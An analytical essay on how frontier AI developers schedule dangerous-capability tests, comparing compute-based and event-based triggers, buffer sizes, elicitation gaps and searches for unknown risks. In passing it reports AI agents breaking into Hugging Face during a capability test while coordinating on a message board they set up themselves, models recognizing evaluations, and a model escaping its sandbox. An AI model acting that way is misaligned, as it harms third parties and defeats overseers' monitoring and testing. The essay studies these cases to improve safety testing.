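Developers cannot run every test on every version of a model, so their safety policies include rules for when to test. The first rules required a developer to test again after a set increase in computing power or a set number of months. Choosing those numbers requires forecasting how quickly a dangerous ability can appear, and events in 2026 tested those forecasts.

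### Multiples of computing power

The first such policy, from Anthropic (2023), committed the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If better methods make each computer twice as useful, effective compute doubles with the same number of computers. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from further training and new tools.

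OpenAI (2023) promised in December to test at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The time between such tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the ninefold yearly increase that Anthropic has since used as an example, effective compute doubles in 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8, so the three-month rule would usually require a test first. The compute rules mattered more within a single large training run. If a run will use ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, a fourfold rule requires one test 40 per cent of the way through and no other before the run ends. A doubling rule requires tests at 20, 40 and 80 per cent. In Baherwani and colleagues' small models,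 an ability could appear in less than 1 per cent of a run, which is much shorter than the gaps between these tests.

A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic added a buffer below each *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Anthropic aimed to set its alarms at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level at one test and has four times as much effective compute at the next. It then has about two thirds of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold, which leaves room for another 1.5-fold increase while the evaluators finish their work. If an alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would restrict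 access to its parameters immediately and consider deleting them.

Scheduling tests by effective compute works if danger rises steadily with effective compute and if a weak form of each ability shows up in tests before the strong form. Both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss, but loss is an average, so it can stay almost the same while a rare ability goes from useless to competent. And in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size, trained on the same data, often differed in what they could do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the main danger of OpenAI's gradual approach is failing to anticipate what is coming just when something discontinuous happens.

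### From fixed numbers to judgment

Anthropic soon loosened its rules. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, because testing every three months had come at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be.

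The version in force since July 2026 has no compute trigger. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. This deadline does not depend on how long staff have already been using the model.

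These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic can test more often than it publishes. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

The other policies have changed in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to events instead of doublings. The events include the planned release of a new frontier model, an agent used only inside the company that substantially advances what AI can do, and a significant change in how people can use an existing model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that the company can run often, along with checks that those tests measure the right things. In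 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that another revision was under way. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another if a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs the most scrutiny, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which can be based on time, computing power, stage of development, who has access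 or what tools the model can use. For its most capable models, it must generally update its report to the regulator at least every six months.

Events are a better guide to when to test than multiples of compute, because they cover changes that use very little compute. But violations of event-based rules are harder to prove. An outsider can check whether a company tested within three months, but the company itself decides whether an improvement was "material". Proof matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

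### How large a buffer would have to be

The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from any policy. It measures differences in ability in months of ordinary progress. Suppose a developer tests every 3 months and needs another 3 months to put safeguards in place after an alarm. Suppose also that a new model can be 7 months ahead of the trend, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities.

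In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level. The trend adds 3 months by the next test and the jump adds 7. The alarm goes off, and the trend adds 3 more while the developer prepares safeguards. The alarm level must therefore be at least 13 months below the danger level. As a formula,

buffer ≥ g(I + R) + J

where *I* is the interval between tests, *R* is the response time, *J* is the largest jump, and *g* is the current speed of progress relative to the old trend.

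| Situation | Calculation | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 3 + 3 | 6 months |
| Jump of 7 months | 3 + 3 + 7 | 13 months |
| Same jump, monthly tests | 1 + 3 + 7 | 11 months |
| Same jump, safeguards ready in advance | 3 + 0 + 7 | 10 months |
| Same jump, progress twice as fast | 2 × (3 + 3) + 7 | 19 months |

Even continuous testing would remove only 3 of the 13 months, because it doesn't affect the jump or the response time. Having safeguards ready before the alarm would also remove 3 months.

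Anthropic's original sixfold buffer equals about 9.8 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year. That would have been long enough for steady progress but about three months too short for the jump. The comparison is rough because a lead on a cybersecurity index may not match the same lead in effective compute. The size of the jump is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of 3 to 13 months implies a buffer of 9 to 19 months.

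A large buffer leads to needless restrictions when no jump comes. With a 13-month buffer and steady progress, the alarm would go off 10 to 13 months before the danger, and the developer might spend most of a year restricting a model that was still safe. A developer could avoid much of this by testing each new model before anyone uses it and holding it back until the safeguards are ready. A jump would then delay the model without exposing its users to danger. The buffer would still matter for harm that can happen during training or testing, or if somebody steals the model.

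The last row of the table is a problem for fixed-date rules, because the same three months cover more progress as AI development speeds up. Halving the pace of development would cut the required buffer from 13 months to 10. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. On the day the essay appeared, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. A pause in releases gives the developer more time to respond before outsiders get access, but it does not by itself limit what staff do with a model internally.

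### Gains after training

A model's abilities can improve substantially after training ends. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, web browsing and programs that run a model in several steps. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. On the relevant benchmark, most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

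A fivefold gain is larger than the fourfold step that triggered Anthropic's tests and uses up most of its sixfold buffer. A twentyfold gain would far exceed both. Anthropic had partly allowed for such gains by counting a model as dangerous if extra work, at under 1 per cent of its training cost, could make it so. But this rule covers only techniques known at the time of the test, and users keep inventing new ones.

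Newer results show even larger effects on particular tasks. In the two-call experiment from November 2026, letting a model apply two skills one after the other raised its success rate from under 8 per cent to between 88 and 100 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the other software they work with. None of these changes would trigger a rule based on training compute.

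### Tests that find too little

*Elicitation* means trying to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. If evaluators put in less effort than a determined attacker would, they will underestimate the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. It also warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might fail a test of an ability it has. A test with only a few attempts can miss an ability that rarely works.

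On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, called Critical. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. The company now believed that Astra, "with the right tools and access", could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test without those tools might therefore have put the model below the threshold.

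Models also increasingly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This does not mean that the model behaved differently as a result, but it leaves evaluators with little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If evaluators see no misbehavior in 1,000 tests and count them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. If they count only the 40 tests in which the model showed no suspicion, that limit rises to about 7 per cent.

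If a model can recognize when it is being tested, evaluators would learn more from tests that resemble ordinary work and from monitoring the model in real use. Testing more often would not fix the problem, because the model could recognize the extra tests as well.

### Harm before release and harm from groups

Companies use new models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. A test scheduled three months after the release of Opus 4.6 would have fallen on 5 May 2026. By then, staff had been using the new model for ten weeks, and Anthropic had announced it four weeks earlier. In this case, it would have been more useful to test when the new model arrived than on a three-month schedule.

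Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review done before internal use, and lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, including alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use.

Even a test before internal use would come too late for dangers that arise during the test itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability test. Evaluators often remove safeguards to learn the most a model can do, which makes a capability test one of the more dangerous times to run a model. A rule for when to test should therefore also specify what protection must be in place before the test begins.

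A testing schedule tied to single models can also miss what groups of models do. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that the abilities of "a large collection of models working together" might be hard to predict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board, so testing one agent in isolation could not have shown what the group would do.

### Dangers on nobody's list

Testing a model on time does not help if the tests don't check for the right ability. Before the flask turned cloudy, Lenski's laboratory already had bacteria in its freezer that could feed weakly on citrate, but the researchers were not routinely checking for that ability.

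AI safety policies have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on having a process to find unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned tests for "emerging risks", but no company described a deliberate search. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, but still no more than 10 per cent on the search for unknown risks.

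The scores reflect what companies promise in their frameworks and may understate what the companies do. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended testing it described in 2022, because its framework did not mention that testing. They also assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. The new version requires the company to explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. This is useful, but it does not commit the company to look for other risks.

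Company policies can also leave out a well-known danger. Anthropic's 2026 policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is for cyberattacks, although the best-documented jump of the year was in writing exploits. Anthropic still tests cyber abilities and publishes the results. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, which Astra met.

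The EU Code goes further than the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, because it requires open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behavior. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic search. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves catastrophes from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate team of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.

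Carpenter and colleagues model their approach on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In one fictional scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and this detail forces insurers to estimate what they would lose. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent and the scenarios to explain causes step by step.

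For AI, a good scenario could also become a test. If someone had written a story in which isolated agents find a place to leave one another notes, evaluators could have set up such a place and watched what the agents did. This method would cost little compared with training a large model, but it can't remove the problem entirely. It depends on what people can imagine, and Erwin doubts that biologists can recognize a potentiating change before its result appears.

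### The case for testing at intervals

Despite these gaps, regular testing with a modest buffer may be enough for most abilities most of the time. Google DeepMind's internal capability index has risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. Developers know in advance when they will increase these and can schedule extra tests. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model after Mythos Preview, also returned to near Anthropic's earlier trend. The 7-month jump in the illustration is a single estimate for one model in one field.

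A steady rise in a capability index supports testing at regular intervals for general ability and for skills that improve with it, but not for an ability that depends on one missing part.

Constant testing has its own drawbacks. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 19 per cent with four tests and 93 per cent with weekly tests. If every alarm pauses training, developers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold or ignore the alarms. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

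Repeating tests takes time that could be spent improving them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. That was the company's reason for lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, and it is a good one if the extra time goes into better tests. The longer interval would be harder to defend if models were changing significantly every few weeks.

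### Following changes, parts and forecasts

An alternative is to test whenever the system changes, which could mean a new tool, a longer memory, further training, access to another network or permission for agents to communicate. This would cover many gains after training and many new combinations. Developers make such changes constantly, so each would get a short automated test, followed by a full evaluation only if the result changed. Anthropic's first policy allowed for testing in stages like this, beginning with a simple multiple-choice test.

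A log of changes would still miss some, such as the means of communication that OpenAI's agents had created for themselves by May, two months before the attack. People who work inside the company might notice such changes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. An internal team at OpenAI did notice the agents' first message board in late May, but the warning did not reach those who needed it. Embedded assessors would therefore need a way to directly alert someone who can stop a test.

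Evaluators with a limited budget can also test components. RepliBench does this for self-replication, and the checks that Rana and Singh propose do it for a system's capacity to evolve. If a necessary component is clearly missing, evaluators can postpone the full test and repeat the component test, which takes fewer resources, after every change. For a few abilities, the component could be an internal precursor instead of a skill. Evaluators should raise the alarm when the last missing component begins to work, even if the model still fails the whole task, because Mythos Preview often went on to full control once it could escape the sandbox. Component tests cannot replace the search for unknown dangers because they require a known list of components.

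Forecasts could help developers decide how large a buffer to use. In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only for internal use and without binding itself to the result. Such forecasts would be more useful if the company recorded them as probabilities and scored them. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If forecasters gave each of ten abilities a 10 per cent chance of appearing and three appeared, their average score would be 0.25. Giving each a 30 per cent chance would have scored 0.21. From these scores, the company would learn that its forecasters had been too confident that the abilities would not appear.

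The same record would replace the guess of seven months with evidence. A developer could predict how far above or below the trend each new model will fall, record the errors, and set the buffer to cover most of them, as Howe did with the timing of induction. To cover 90 per cent of future errors, the developer needs at least nine past forecasts, and with only nine the buffer must be as wide as the largest error. A company that releases four major models a year would need more than two years to collect nine forecasts. Companies could collect them sooner by sharing their records, although they use similar methods and may all be surprised by the same model.
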